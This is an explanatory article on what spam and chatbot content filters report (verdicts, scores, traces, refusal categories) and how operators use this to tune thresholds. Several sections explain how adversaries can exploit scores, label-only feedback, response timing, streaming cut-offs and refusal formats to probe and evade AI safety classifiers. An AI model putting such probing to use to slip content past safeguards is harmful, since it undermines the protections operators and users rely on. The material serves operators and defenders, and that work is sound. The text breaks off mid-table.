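# What Content Filters Reveal: Traces, Scores and Explanations as Help to Operators and to Adversaries

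## How a content filter decides and what it can report

A content filter is a classifier, or a set of classifiers and rules, that decides whether text or an image may pass. Mail servers use filters to keep unwanted advertising out of inboxes, and companies that offer chatbots place them between the public and the language model. Each filter looks for one or more categories of content, such as violence, hate or spam. Many filters also return which category matched, how strongly, and sometimes why. Operators use this information to correct the filter's mistakes, but adversaries can also use it to get prohibited content past the filter.

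SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter for mail servers, runs every incoming message through a long list of tests. Each test that matches adds points to a total, though a few subtract them, and the program marks the message as spam once the total reaches a threshold, which is 5.0 by default. In a 2004 complaint in SpamAssassin's *False Positives*, a user reported that the program kept marking genuine mail from his friends as spam. Two tests had matched. One added 2.8 points because the friends' address did not fit the route recorded in the message headers, and the other added 2.4 because the headers contained a phrase with "opt" in it, for a total of 5.2.

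Unlike the spam filter, which has hand-written tests, a filter around a chatbot usually relies on trained classifiers, often small language models themselves. An input classifier reads the user's prompt before the chatbot answers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware, describes one. An output classifier reads the answer as the chatbot produces it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that uses both, built by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which began with a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. The team then put a classifier that needs little compute in front of one that needs more. In one version, the first classifier read everything and sent roughly 10% of traffic to the second.

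### One message, step by step

Suppose a novelist on a writing website asks the site's chatbot to add tension to a scene in which a smuggler stabs a guard. Before the request reaches the chatbot, the website sends it to a filter that covers violence, self-harm and hate. The filter scores how strongly the message matches each category on a scale from 0 to 1, giving it 0.62 for violence, 0.04 for self-harm and 0.02 for hate. It then compares each score with a threshold, the value at which it acts. The filter blocks the message if the threshold for violence is 0.5, but lets it through to the chatbot if the threshold is 0.7. Along with its verdict (blocked or allowed), the filter may send a report back to the website.

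The filter blocks a message when *s* ≥ *t* for at least one category, where *s* is the message's score in that category and *t* is the category's threshold. SpamAssassin instead adds the points from all its tests and compares the total with a single threshold. Several weak signals can therefore add up to block a message that none would have been enough to block alone, as happened to the mail in the 2004 complaint.

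Changing the threshold doesn't change the novelist's message or its score. The score reflects how violent the text looks to the classifier, but websites differ in how much violence they accept, so some filters let the organisation that uses them set the threshold. *FlexGuard* (2026), for instance, describes a filter that scores risk from 0 to 100 and acts at 20, 40 or 60 for strict, moderate or loose enforcement. A text that scores 50 fails under the strict and moderate settings but passes under the loose one.

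### Errors and how to count them

If the writing website permits violence in fiction, a filter that blocks the novelist has produced a false positive, meaning that it has flagged acceptable content. If a real threat against a real person also scores 0.62 and the threshold is 0.7, the filter lets the threat pass, which is a false negative. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark study of language models as moderators, gives a real example of each. One model flagged a harmless remark that a person had made about themselves, and a different model passed the statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which contains no slur or swear word. Both mistakes are common near the edge of a policy because, as *HaloGuard 1.0* points out, journalists, lawyers and people seeking help use much the same vocabulary as people with harmful aims.

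Four counts are enough to measure a filter. True positives (TP) are violating messages that the filter flags, and true negatives (TN) are acceptable messages that it lets through. False positives (FP) are acceptable messages that it flags, and false negatives (FN) are violating messages that it lets through. The table shows an invented day on the writing website, with 1,000 messages, 50 of which break the rules. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags 70 messages, 40 of them correctly. At 0.7, it flags 35, 30 of them correctly.

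| Measure | Formula | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of flagged messages that break the rules | TP / (TP + FP) | 40/70 = 57% | 30/35 = 86% |
| Recall: share of rule-breaking messages that the filter flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 40/50 = 80% | 30/50 = 60% |
| False-positive rate: share of acceptable messages that it flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 30/950 = 3.2% | 5/950 = 0.5% |
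| False-negative rate: share of rule-breaking messages that it misses | FN / (TP + FN) | 10/50 = 20% | 20/50 = 40% |

The higher threshold spares 25 innocent users and lets 10 more violations through. Which is better depends on how much harm each error does. *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* notes that for most people who filter spam, losing a genuine letter is much worse than seeing an advertisement. The developers of an older version of SpamAssassin set its points to produce roughly one false positive in 2,500 genuine messages. *ExpGuard* (2026), which concerns filters for finance, health care and law, treats the false-negative rate as the most important figure for safety-critical uses. It also accounts for both errors by measuring recall with the false-positive rate fixed at 1% or 5%.

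A low false-positive rate can still mean that most flags are wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a false-negative rate of 9.5% for its smaller model, averaged over seven benchmarks. These are the maker's own figures. If one prompt in a hundred were harmful, a filter with those rates would rightly flag about 90 of 10,000 prompts and wrongly flag about 426, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer hard cases than a benchmark, so the real share of correct flags may be higher, but it still falls when harmless messages vastly outnumber harmful ones. Companies that run filters at scale therefore also watch the share of all traffic that the filter stops. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% for their final system in a trial on real traffic, against 0.38% for its predecessor. This measure counts right and wrong flags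 together and leaves out misses.

### Verdict, score, trace and explanation

The filter's output determines how much an operator can learn about a wrong flag. If the filter returns only a verdict, the writing website learns only that it blocked the novelist. If the filter also returns a score (violence, 0.62), the website can see that the text was flagged for violence, narrowly exceeded the threshold of 0.5, and would have passed at 0.7. Some filters round the score to a named level such as low, medium or high.

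A score of 0.62 means a 62% chance that the message breaks the rules only if the filter is well calibrated, meaning that about 62 of every 100 messages with that score violate the policy. Microsoft Learn's *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API* warns against reading the scores of OpenAI's moderation service as probabilities. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a filter that answers with only a label to one that first writes out its reasoning, and found that 99.8% of the reasoning filter's scores were zero or one. Such scores add almost nothing to the verdict and leave no room to adjust the threshold. With false positives limited to 1%, the reasoning filter kept only about a tenth of its recall.

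A trace is a structured record of what each part of a filter found and did on one request. SpamAssassin writes one into the headers of the mail it checks. SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* shows a sample from a spam message that got through. It lists the verdict (not spam), the total score (1.3), the score required for a spam verdict (9.0) and the names of the six tests that matched. The mail server's operator can look up the points for each test and find that exclamation marks in the subject line added the most. Chatbot filters also return traces. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes a record of each category, its level and whether the filter acted. Operators can receive this record even for filters they have set not to block.

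An explanation gives the reasons for a filter's decision, in words, highlighted text or weights attached to features of the content. When a filter adds points, the trace is nearly an explanation already, because it shows that the total of 5.2 came from 2.8 plus 2.4 and nothing else. A neural network has no such list, and all of its parameters, about 0.8 billion in the smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model, can affect a single answer. If such a filter returns the sentence "blocked because the text describes a stabbing", someone had to build a way to produce that sentence in addition to the score, and it may not match what happened inside the classifier.

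### Who wants what from a report

Those with a stake in these details include the provider, the operator and the end user. The provider builds and runs the filter. It wants customers to find and report errors, but it does not want to help a rival or an attacker copy its product. The operator, such as the writing website, uses the filter in its own product and can adjust it. When a novelist objects to a decision, the operator needs to know which category matched and by how much, since the remedy might be a new threshold, an exception for fiction or a complaint to the provider. The end user, here the novelist, is the person whose content goes through the filter, and mostly wants to know whether to reword the request or contest the decision. One organisation can hold two of these roles, as an internet provider does when it runs SpamAssassin on its own servers and writes its own rules.

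The adversary is someone who tries to get prohibited content past the filter. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2004) describes spammers' aim in machine-learning terms as making spam and legitimate mail impossible to tell apart. To do this, they need to know whether a message got through and, if it didn't, what to change. The novelist wants to know nearly the same things. An adversary can therefore use details that help an operator understand why the filter blocked a harmless message to work out what to alter in a harmful one.

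Writers on spam saw this trade-off long before chatbots. *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical POW Exchange* (2007) proposed that mail servers make delivery harder the more a message looks like spam. It argued that finely graded resistance encourages honest senders to tidy up their mail and reduces the harm when the filter misjudges them. But the same grading lets a spammer submit successive versions of a message to find one that meets less resistance. SpamAssassin's *Some Tips for Legitimate Senders to Avoid False Positives* recommends running a draft through the program, checking which tests matched and how many points each one added, and rephrasing the sentences responsible. Spammers can follow the same procedure. The consultant Simon Waters, in CircleID's *False Positives and Ignorance*, observed that they had long been writing their mail to score low on the program's public rules.

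Waters also gave a reason to think that disclosure need not favour the adversary. Rules are only useful if genuine senders can satisfy them more easily than spammers can. An honest company loses nothing by dropping exclamation marks or correcting its domain records. How much a reported detail helps an adversary then depends on whether they can change the feature it identifies and still send what they wanted. Spammers can drop exclamation marks just as easily, so a report that names them reveals a test that is easy to evade. A spammer cannot readily change the sender's IP address, an example from the 2007 proposal, so a report that names it is much less help. Filters that assess the meaning of a text fall somewhere between, because someone sending a threat can easily swap one verb for another but cannot remove the threat and still send the message they intended.

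### Three kinds of access

What an adversary can learn also depends on their access to the filter. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attackers who can only send queries (a query is one request and its response) from attackers who know the system from the inside. It further divides the query-only attackers into those who see final labels and those who see confidence scores.

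Suppose a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks a prohibited message that scores 0.62. The adversary changes a few words, and the score drops to 0.53. If the filter reports only verdicts, the adversary sees "blocked" both times and cannot tell that the change helped. Seeing the scores would show the adversary that the message had moved three quarters of the way to the threshold, and that the change was worth keeping. Hiding the scores makes it harder to find a version that passes, but Vassilev and colleagues report that neural networks remain open to evasion (changes to content that make a classifier misjudge it) even when the attacker sees only labels.

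Having the model itself is a stronger position than either. Anyone who has downloaded an open filter can compute as many scores as they like on their own machine without the provider or operator noticing, and can calculate how each part of the text affects the score. SpamAssassin has always been open, and Astroware has published the parameters of its *HaloGuard 1.0* models. Withholding scores from a report conceals little about filters like these, although a downloaded copy does not include the threshold a particular operator has chosen or any private rules the operator has added.

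## What current filters return, field by field

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all document what their filters return, and each uses a different format. AWS offers Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters that operators configure for their own applications. Microsoft puts filters around the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud. OpenAI runs a free moderation endpoint, an address where developers send text or images and get scores back. Anthropic has built classifiers into its newer Claude models that can stop a request before or during the answer. In each case the report goes to the operator's software, and the end user sees only what the operator passes on. However, an adversary who opens a developer account receives the same fields, but not another customer's settings.

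The table compares the formats documented in 2026. It also includes Claude's 2025 format, because Claude's has changed the most. Bedrock has two rows because AWS now offers both separate checks that return numbers and an older filter that returns levels.

| Filter | Categories | Score or level | Matched text | Action | Explanation | Reports content that passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, configured guardrail | 6, plus the operator's own topics, words and patterns | None, low, medium, high | Words, patterns, personal data | Block, mask or none | A reason for the action | In full or detect mode |
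| Bedrock, separate checks | 5 for content, 3 for prompt attacks, plus personal data | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 | Character positions of personal data | None, the operator decides | None | Yes |
| Azure OpenAI | 4, plus optional detectors | Safe, low, medium, high; yes or no for the optional detectors | Name of the blocklist, source of copied code, position of unsupported claims | Filtered or not | Standard error message | Yes, with annotations on |
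| OpenAI moderation | 13 | 0 to 1, unrounded | None, only whether text or image | None, a flag only | None | Yes |
| Claude, 2025 | None | None | None | Refusal | None | No |
| Claude, 2026 | 5, or null | None | None | Refusal, with an optional retry on another model | One sentence, or null | No |

### Levels and scores

Bedrock's older filter covers insults, hate, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, which are attempts to make a chatbot ignore its instructions. According to AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter*, each entry in the response has the classifier's confidence level (none, low, medium or high) and can also include the filter strength set by the operator, which uses the same four words. Raising the strength lowers the confidence needed to block text. Anyone who sees both values can tell roughly how far the text was from the blocking threshold.

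Azure grades severity instead of confidence. Microsoft defines four levels for each of its main categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). In the violence category, "low" includes violent scenes in fiction that don't glorify or endorse the violence, "medium" includes threats and more graphic depictions, and "high" includes terrorist propaganda and the planning of attacks. The novelist's stabbing scene would probably be rated low and pass a filter that acts at medium. Each level combines how graphic a text is with its apparent purpose, and an operator cannot separate the two afterwards.

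Microsoft's description of the threshold settings appears to mislabel the Low setting as "least restrictive". Low is the strictest setting available because it flags everything of low severity and above. An operator who relied on the label and chose Low to minimize filtering would get the most filtering instead.

The newer Bedrock checks date from 16 June 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes them as a tool for agents, programs in which a language model plans, calls other software and works through many steps. The operator chooses which checks to run at each step. The checks return numbers between 0 and 1 and never block anything themselves, according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*.

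AWS's *Score definitions* limits the severity score to six values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The technical reference, AWS's *GuardrailChecksContentFilterResultEntry*, defines the score only as a decimal number from 0.0 to 1.0, which suggests that any value in between is possible. AWS's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* gives the same six values for the confidence that a piece of personal data is present. In an independent trial, Jinno (2026), in *[Update] InvokeGuardrailChecks API has been added to Amazon Bedrock!*, ran a set of short test sentences through the checks, and every score was one of the six values.

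The steps between scores limit how finely an operator can set a threshold. A threshold of 0.7 has the same effect as one of 0.8, because no score lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Sample code from AWS nevertheless uses 0.7 for personal data. AWS also suggests that a financial application might block at 0.4 and a creative writing tool only at 0.8.

Jinno also found that a score can depend on the language. "People like you do not deserve respect" scored 0.6 for insults in English, but its Japanese equivalent scored 0.2. The Japanese version scored lower in four of the five sentence pairs Jinno compared. Five pairs are too few to measure the gap, but they suggest that a threshold chosen on English text may let more through in Japanese.

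OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns much finer scores. *Moderation* shows a sample response for a still from a war film, with scores of 0.8599265510337075 for violence and about 0.38 for graphic violence. The endpoint flags the image for violence but not for graphic violence. It doesn't report the threshold for either category, so an operator can only infer the thresholds from many responses.

A score of 0.8 means different things at OpenAI and AWS. OpenAI defines its score as the model's confidence that the content belongs to the category. AWS defines severity as how strongly the content matches the category, and states that it does not measure the model's confidence. A mild insult that a classifier easily recognises could therefore score high on OpenAI's definition and low on AWS's. An operator who switches between the two services cannot keep the old thresholds. Operators who stay with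 OpenAI may also have to revise theirs, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint.

The scores are also more reliable in some categories than in others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, a measure that summarises precision over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The area ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. OpenAI ran these tests itself, on datasets available in September 2024. An operator cannot tell from an individual response that the score for threatening harassment is less reliable than the one for sexual content.

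### Reports on content that passed

Bedrock's trace setting determines whether operators see near misses. AWS's *GuardrailConfiguration* lists three values for it: `disabled`, `enabled` and `enabled_full`. The first returns no trace. The other two differ in whether they include content that was not "detected". AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) counts content as detected only if it breaches the operator's own configuration. The ordinary response contains only those breaches, and the full version adds the entries that did not breach the configuration. Suppose the novelist's scene matches violence with low confidence and the operator's setting lets low confidence through. An `enabled` trace would omit the match, while an `enabled_full` trace would include it.

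Even a full trace includes word lists and the operator's own text patterns only when something matches them, so it doesn't list the forbidden words that the message avoided. Operators can also choose detect mode, described in AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, in which the guardrail reports what it finds but takes no action.

Besides findings, AWS's *GuardrailTraceAssessment* has a field for the model's output. If that field keeps the text as the model wrote it, an operator who shows an end user the whole trace also shows them the answer that the guardrail blocked.

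Azure reports a match and the action taken on it in separate fields. For its optional detectors, which look for prompt attacks, copied text and personal data among other things, Microsoft sets "detected" to true when the detector finds a match and "filtered" to true when the service has acted on it. A prompt attack with "detected" true and "filtered" false has reached the model. For the four main categories, Microsoft returns a severity level instead of "detected", even for content that the filter doesn't block. A copy of the documentation from mid-2025 shows that Microsoft was already using these fields.

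Another Azure field shows when no filtering took place. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through anyway and the response contains an error with the message "The contents are not filtered". Operators need to know this so they can hold the answer back or check it another way. An adversary who could see the same error would know that the filter had not checked the answer.

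OpenAI's endpoint returns all 13 scores whether or not it flags the content. A developer can also request the scores along with a generated answer, in which case the model answers as usual and the developer decides what to do. By contrast, a request that passes Claude's classifiers returns an answer but no information about how close the request came to being refused.

### Matched text and the rules behind it

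Scores and levels don't show which part of a message caused the match, but Bedrock sometimes returns that part. The fields in AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* include the word that matched a list and the personal data that matched a detector. For a pattern that the operator wrote, they include both the matching text and the pattern itself. For grounding, a check on whether an answer agrees with its source documents, the response gives both the score and the threshold. Someone who can read these fields doesn't need to work out the rule by trial and error. For denied topics, which operators define in their own words, the response gives the topic's name, such as "Fiduciary Advice", but no score or passage.

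The newer checks return the position of each match instead of the matched text. In a sample from AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores*, an email address runs from character 12 to character 28 of the message. The operator's software can use those numbers to mask the address. Logging positions also keeps out the personal data that the older responses would copy into the log. The list stops at 1,000 items, and a separate field shows when there were more.

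Azure lets operators create blocklists of terms for the filter to stop. When a prompt matches a blocklist, the response gives the list's identifier and whether Azure filtered the prompt, but not the matching term, so an operator with hundreds of terms in a list still has to find the one responsible. However, the operator chooses the identifier, and one that names a language or a product reveals something even without the term.

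For copied program code, Microsoft returns the address of a public repository that contains the same code, along with the licence. This is unusually good evidence for a filter's decision, because the operator can open the page and compare the code. OpenAI provides much less evidence, only a field that records whether a category's score came from the text, the image or both.

### Claude's refusals in 2025 and 2026

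In the format Anthropic documented in 2025, when a classifier stopped a response, the response ended with only the stop reason "refusal". It gave no category and no message for the end user, so operators had to write that message themselves. They also had to remove the refused turn from the conversation, or every later turn would be refused too. When a customer complained about a wrongly refused question, the operator had only the question itself to help explain the refusal.

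By September 2026, refusals came with added details. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a category field with five named values: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning, and other violations of the usage policy. For most of them, Anthropic warns that harmless work can also trigger the classifier. The category affects whether the operator pays for a refusal that arrives before any output.

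The explanation field holds a sentence for people to read. In Anthropic's sample, the explanation is that the request "could enable cyber harm", which only repeats the category in more words. Anthropic warns that the wording is not stable and advises developers to display it rather than write software that depends on it. A program that searches for a particular phrase might break when the wording changes, so the category is safer for software to use.

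When a refusal doesn't fit any named category, both the category and the explanation are null (empty). Anthropic describes this as a normal and permanent result. Operators are no better informed about these refusals than they were in 2025, and software that assumes every refusal has a category will fail on them.

The details don't include the location of the offending words. If a prompt asks for the model's private reasoning, those words may be in the user's message, the operator's standing instructions or a tool description, and Anthropic recommends checking all three. Character positions like Bedrock's would spare an operator that search, but AWS supplies them only for personal data, where the match is a definite string of characters.

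Between 2025 and 2026, AWS and Anthropic both added detail to what their filters return, but neither shows precisely how close a request came to the limit. The new AWS scores have six levels, and Claude's refusals still include no score.

### How much one response can carry

The formats differ widely in how much a single response can reveal. If a filter can return *n* different responses, each one carries at most log₂ *n* bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A bare verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit. A Bedrock response that gives one of four levels for each of six categories can take 4⁶ = 4,096 forms, so it carries at most 12 bits.

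| What the response contains | Possible responses | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only (Claude, 2025) | 2 | 1 bit |
| No refusal, five categories or null (Claude, 2026) | 7 | 2.8 bits |
| One score with two decimals | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| Four categories with four levels (Azure) | 256 | 8 bits |
| Six categories with four levels (Bedrock) | 4,096 | 12 bits |
| Eight categories with six steps (newer Bedrock checks) | about 1.7 million | 20.7 bits |
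| Thirteen scores, if rounded to two decimals (OpenAI) | 101¹³ | 87 bits |

OpenAI doesn't round its scores, so the real limit on what they can reveal is several hundred bits. The extra digits make very small changes visible. If a new wording moves a score from 0.8599 to 0.8591, rounding to two decimals would give 0.86 both times and hide the change.

In practice a response carries much less than its upper limit, mainly because some responses are far more common than others. The average information in a response is

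*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each possible response. *H* reaches the upper limit only when all responses are equally likely. On the invented day at the writing website, the filter flagged 70 of 1,000 messages at the lower threshold, so a verdict carried about 0.37 bits on average. If a filter flags 0.05% of traffic, the share that Cunningham and colleagues reported for their final system, the figure falls to about 0.006 bits. Most verdicts merely confirm what everyone expected.

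Levels also carry less information when most messages get the same one. Suppose each of Bedrock's six categories returns "none" for 97% of messages and each of the other three levels for 1%. One category then carries about 0.24 bits, and all six carry about 1.5 bits instead of 12. The true total would be lower still because the categories overlap. In an AWS example, a question about using a knife for murder scores 1.0 for violence and 0.8 for misconduct, and anyone who knew the first score could have guessed that the second would be high. Sending the same message again reveals nothing new if the filter gives the same answer each time.

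These averages describe ordinary traffic, but an adversary can choose what to send. If a message has an even chance of being blocked, the verdict gives the sender one bit of information. Adversaries who send messages that score close to the threshold therefore learn far more from each response than the novelist does.

The number of bits in a field also doesn't measure how useful it is. Identifying one word in a 100-word message takes 6.6 bits, about as many as a score with two decimals. Someone revising the message can tell from the score how serious the problem is, but needs the word to know what to change.

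### Signals outside the report

Even if an operator withholds the whole report, response times can reveal part of what it contains. Microsoft estimates that its filters add 50 to 100 milliseconds at each intervention point, where the service scans text. It supports four of these points, so a request that passes through all of them could take 0.2 to 0.4 seconds longer. A filter that stops a prompt before the model starts writing can also reply sooner than the model would have. In a two-stage system like the one Cunningham and colleagues built, a measurable extra delay would show that the first classifier had passed a message to the second. Network delays and the length of the answer also affect response times, so a single measurement is weak evidence of what the filter did.

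The point where an answer breaks off is easier to see, because many chatbots stream their answers, displaying the text while the model is still writing it. Microsoft sends the text in segments and stops when the filter finds something to block, so the end user knows that the problem lies at or shortly before the break. Claude can also stop in the middle of an answer. Anthropic instructs operators to discard the unfinished text, but a streaming application has already shown it by then. Holding the text back until the filter has checked all of it removes this signal but makes users wait longer for the first word.

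The form and wording of a refusal can reveal which part of the system produced it. In 2025, Anthropic listed three forms: a classifier produced the stop reason "refusal", a failed input check produced an error code, and the model itself declined in ordinary text. If operators pass these on unchanged, end users can tell them apart. *STACK* (2025), a paper on attacks against safeguards with several components, treats knowing which component acted as an advantage for the attacker.

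Standard messages can also reveal what a filter is looking for. When Bedrock blocks something, it returns a fixed text that the operator wrote. In one AWS example, the text apologises for being unable to give "fiduciary advice", so an end user learns the forbidden topic without seeing a trace. Fixed text is also easy to distinguish from a model's own refusals, which tend to vary in wording. Masking reveals even more, because an end user who sees a name replaced with "{NAME}" knows which word matched and what type of data the filter took it for.

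Claude's fallback feature lets an operator have a refused request retried on another Claude model. The response then includes the name of the model that wrote the answer, a marker for the handover and the category of the refusal. Some applications display the model's name so that users can see what they are paying for, which also reveals that a classifier triggered the switch. In the default mode, the choice of fallback model depends on the refusal category, so the name may also hint at the reason.

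After a refusal, Anthropic's system can send later turns of the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those turns contain no handover mark, because no model has refused them, but the model name still shows the change. Even if the name is hidden, the user may notice a longer wait when a classifier stops a streamed request before any output, because the first text arrives only after the refused attempt has run and the fallback attempt has begun.

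## How operators use scores and traces to correct a filter

To set a filter's threshold, an operator needs the scores of many messages and a person's judgement of whether each one broke the rules. Operators usually start by running the filter on real traffic without letting it block anything. They log its reports and have people label a sample of the messages as violating or acceptable. By comparing the labels with the scores, the operator can estimate how many errors each possible threshold would cause and choose one for each category. The operator then turns blocking on and measures again whenever the filter or the traffic changes.

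### Running the filter without blocking

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities* introduced Bedrock's detect mode in April 2025 as a way to see how a configuration would perform before it affects anyone. In AWS's example, an operator has set the violence filter to high strength, so it would block text even at low confidence. In detect mode, the trace records a low-confidence match for violence and the action "NONE". An operator who would rather let such text through can lower the strength, rerun the evaluation, and switch the action to "BLOCK" once the results look right.

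Takakuni (2025), in *Detect mode is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, tested detect mode with a short insult. The trace recorded the insult at high confidence, but the model still answered with a list of songs. The response ended with the same stop reason as an ordinary answer. This matters for logging because the sample code that Takakuni adapted prints the trace only when the guardrail has intervened, which it never does in detect mode. An operator who copied that code unchanged would collect an empty log and might conclude that the filter had found nothing.

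Azure has two actions, "annotate" and "annotate and block". "Annotate" returns the findings and lets the content through, but Microsoft offers it only for models and not for agents. Microsoft also limits which filters an operator may switch to it. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, in early 2025 any customer could turn off the jailbreak detector, which looks for attempts to make a model break its rules, but needed approval to turn off the filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, even partially. Operators without approval can choose the High setting, which blocks only the most severe content. Microsoft still returns annotations for the lower levels, so operators can see in the log what a stricter setting would have stopped.

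An Azure operator can also name a guardrail in an individual request, and that guardrail then overrides the usual one. The operator can therefore send the same stored prompts through two configurations and compare the results.

When operators test a filter without letting it block messages, everything it would have rightly stopped gets through. They can avoid this by replaying stored messages through it, or by keeping the old filter active while the new one only reports.

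### Choosing a threshold from a labelled log

Suppose the writing website logs 10,000 requests with their violence scores, and its moderators find that 100 of the requests break the rules. The table shows how the filter would have handled these invented requests at two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 92 | 85 |
| Violations missed | 8 | 15 |
| Acceptable requests blocked | 297 | 99 |
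| Precision | 92/389 = 24% | 85/184 = 46% |
| Recall | 92/100 = 92% | 85/100 = 85% |
| False-positive rate | 297/9,900 = 3% | 99/9,900 = 1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 spares 198 acceptable requests but misses seven more violations. To choose between the two thresholds, the operator has to decide how many wrongful blocks, *λ*, are as bad as one missed violation. Measured in wrongful blocks, the total harm is 297 + 8*λ* at 0.5 and 99 + 15*λ* at 0.7. Total harm is lower at 0.7 when 7*λ* is less than 198, or when *λ* is below about 28. An operator who thinks a miss is as bad as ten wrongful blocks should therefore choose 0.7, and one who thinks it is as bad as fifty should choose 0.5. The operator can't get *λ* from the log, because *λ* depends on what a violation on this particular website can lead to.

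The answer also depends on how common violations are. *Safety-Flag* gives the general formula for the average cost per message,

*R* = (1 − *π*) *FA* + *πλ* *Miss*,

where *π* is the share of messages that violate the policy, *FA* is the false-positive rate and *Miss* is the false-negative rate. If violations were twice as common on the website and both error rates stayed the same, the higher threshold would spare 196 acceptable requests and miss 14 more violations. The break-even point would fall from 28 to 14. Two websites with the same filter and the same view of how bad a miss is could therefore need different thresholds.

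The figure of 28 is uncertain because it rests on only seven violations. Chance could easily have made that number 3 or 14 in another batch of 10,000, and the break-even point would then have been 66 or 14, respectively. Labelling more ordinary traffic is a slow way to get a firmer figure, since 99 of every 100 requests are acceptable. The moderators can use scores to reduce the labelling. They can label every request that scores above, say, 0.3 and only a random sample of the rest, then scale up the counts from the sample. They still need the sample because a violation that the filter misses entirely will score close to zero.

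The website should repeat the calculation for self-harm and for hate, each with its own labels and *λ*. A missed message about suicide may do far more harm than a missed insult, and a filter can be much more accurate in one category than in another.

### What a log of verdicts leaves out

Suppose the filter had run at a threshold of 0.5 and returned only "blocked" or "allowed". The log would contain 389 blocked requests and 9,611 allowed ones. By labeling the blocked requests, the moderators could find that the precision was 24%, but not that 205 of the 389 would have passed at 0.7, or that 198 of those 205 were acceptable. To find that out, the website would have to run the requests again at each new threshold, if the provider lets it change the threshold at all. If the log included scores, the moderators could use the same labels to work this out for any higher threshold.

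The misses would be harder to find, because a random sample of 1,000 allowed requests would contain, on average, fewer than one of the eight violations that got through. With scores, the moderators could start with the requests just below the threshold and work down.

If the verdicts also lacked a category, the website could not tell whether its threshold for violence or for self-harm had caused the wrongful blocks. It could only loosen both, which would reduce recall in a category that may have been working well.

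### A banking question flagged as a jailbreak

A trace can identify the responsible filter even when it contains no scores. In May 2025, a developer on OpenAI's forum described such a case in *Avoiding jailbreak flag at a Generation flag in RAG*. The developer's program searched documents for relevant procedures and sent them with the user's question to GPT-4o mini on Azure. One question, in Polish, was about the main types of capital relationships when creating credit concentration risk groups. Azure refused the prompt, and the log entry for the refusal was from the fifth attempt.

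The developer learned from the error message only that the prompt had triggered the content policy and should be modified. The attached record showed a "safe" rating for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and showed "jailbreak" as both detected and filtered. The developer could therefore rule out the first four filters and see that changing their severity thresholds would not help.

The record didn't identify the text that caused the match. The developer posted only the question, but the prompt also contained the retrieved procedures. The detector may have reacted to the procedures, since banking rules contain many instructions and prohibitions, or to the procedures and question together. The language may also have been the cause. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* lists eight languages in which Microsoft trained and tested the detector. Polish is not one of them, and Microsoft warns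 that quality may vary in other languages. The developer also had no score showing how strongly the prompt matched, and no severity level to adjust.

The developer could narrow down the cause by sending the question without the procedures, or by sending both in English. Microsoft also recommends marking retrieved documents in the prompt so that its filters can distinguish them from the user's words. That might help if the detector had mistaken the bank's instructions for the user's. Switching the jailbreak detector to annotate mode would let the question through, but also real attacks.

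When a filter in one of the four main categories is at fault, Microsoft advises operators to check the content against the category's definition and then try another severity threshold. But its troubleshooting advice repeats the mix-up in its threshold labels by listing "High blocking" as a possible reason a filter stops legitimate content.

If a new threshold doesn't solve the problem, operators can build a custom category or report the case. Microsoft asks them to include in the report the flagged content, its context, the adjustments already tried, logs or screenshots, and the reason the service gave. Operators can include that reason only if the filter returns more than a verdict.

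### Measuring calibration

The website chose its threshold by counting errors, so it didn't need a score of 0.7 to mean a 70% chance of a violation. Many operators would like to read scores as probabilities, for instance to block content automatically when a violation is at least 95% likely and send the rest to a person. They can do this only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the items scored 0.7 are violations, and likewise for other scores.

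Researchers usually measure calibration by comparing a filter's confidence in its decisions with how often those decisions are right. If a filter gives a message a 90% probability of being unsafe and blocks it, its confidence is 0.9. If it gives another message a 20% probability and allows it, its confidence in that decision is 0.8. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the researcher sorts the decisions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins that contain more decisions:

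ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of decisions in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Here is an invented example with 100 decisions.

| Decisions in bin | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
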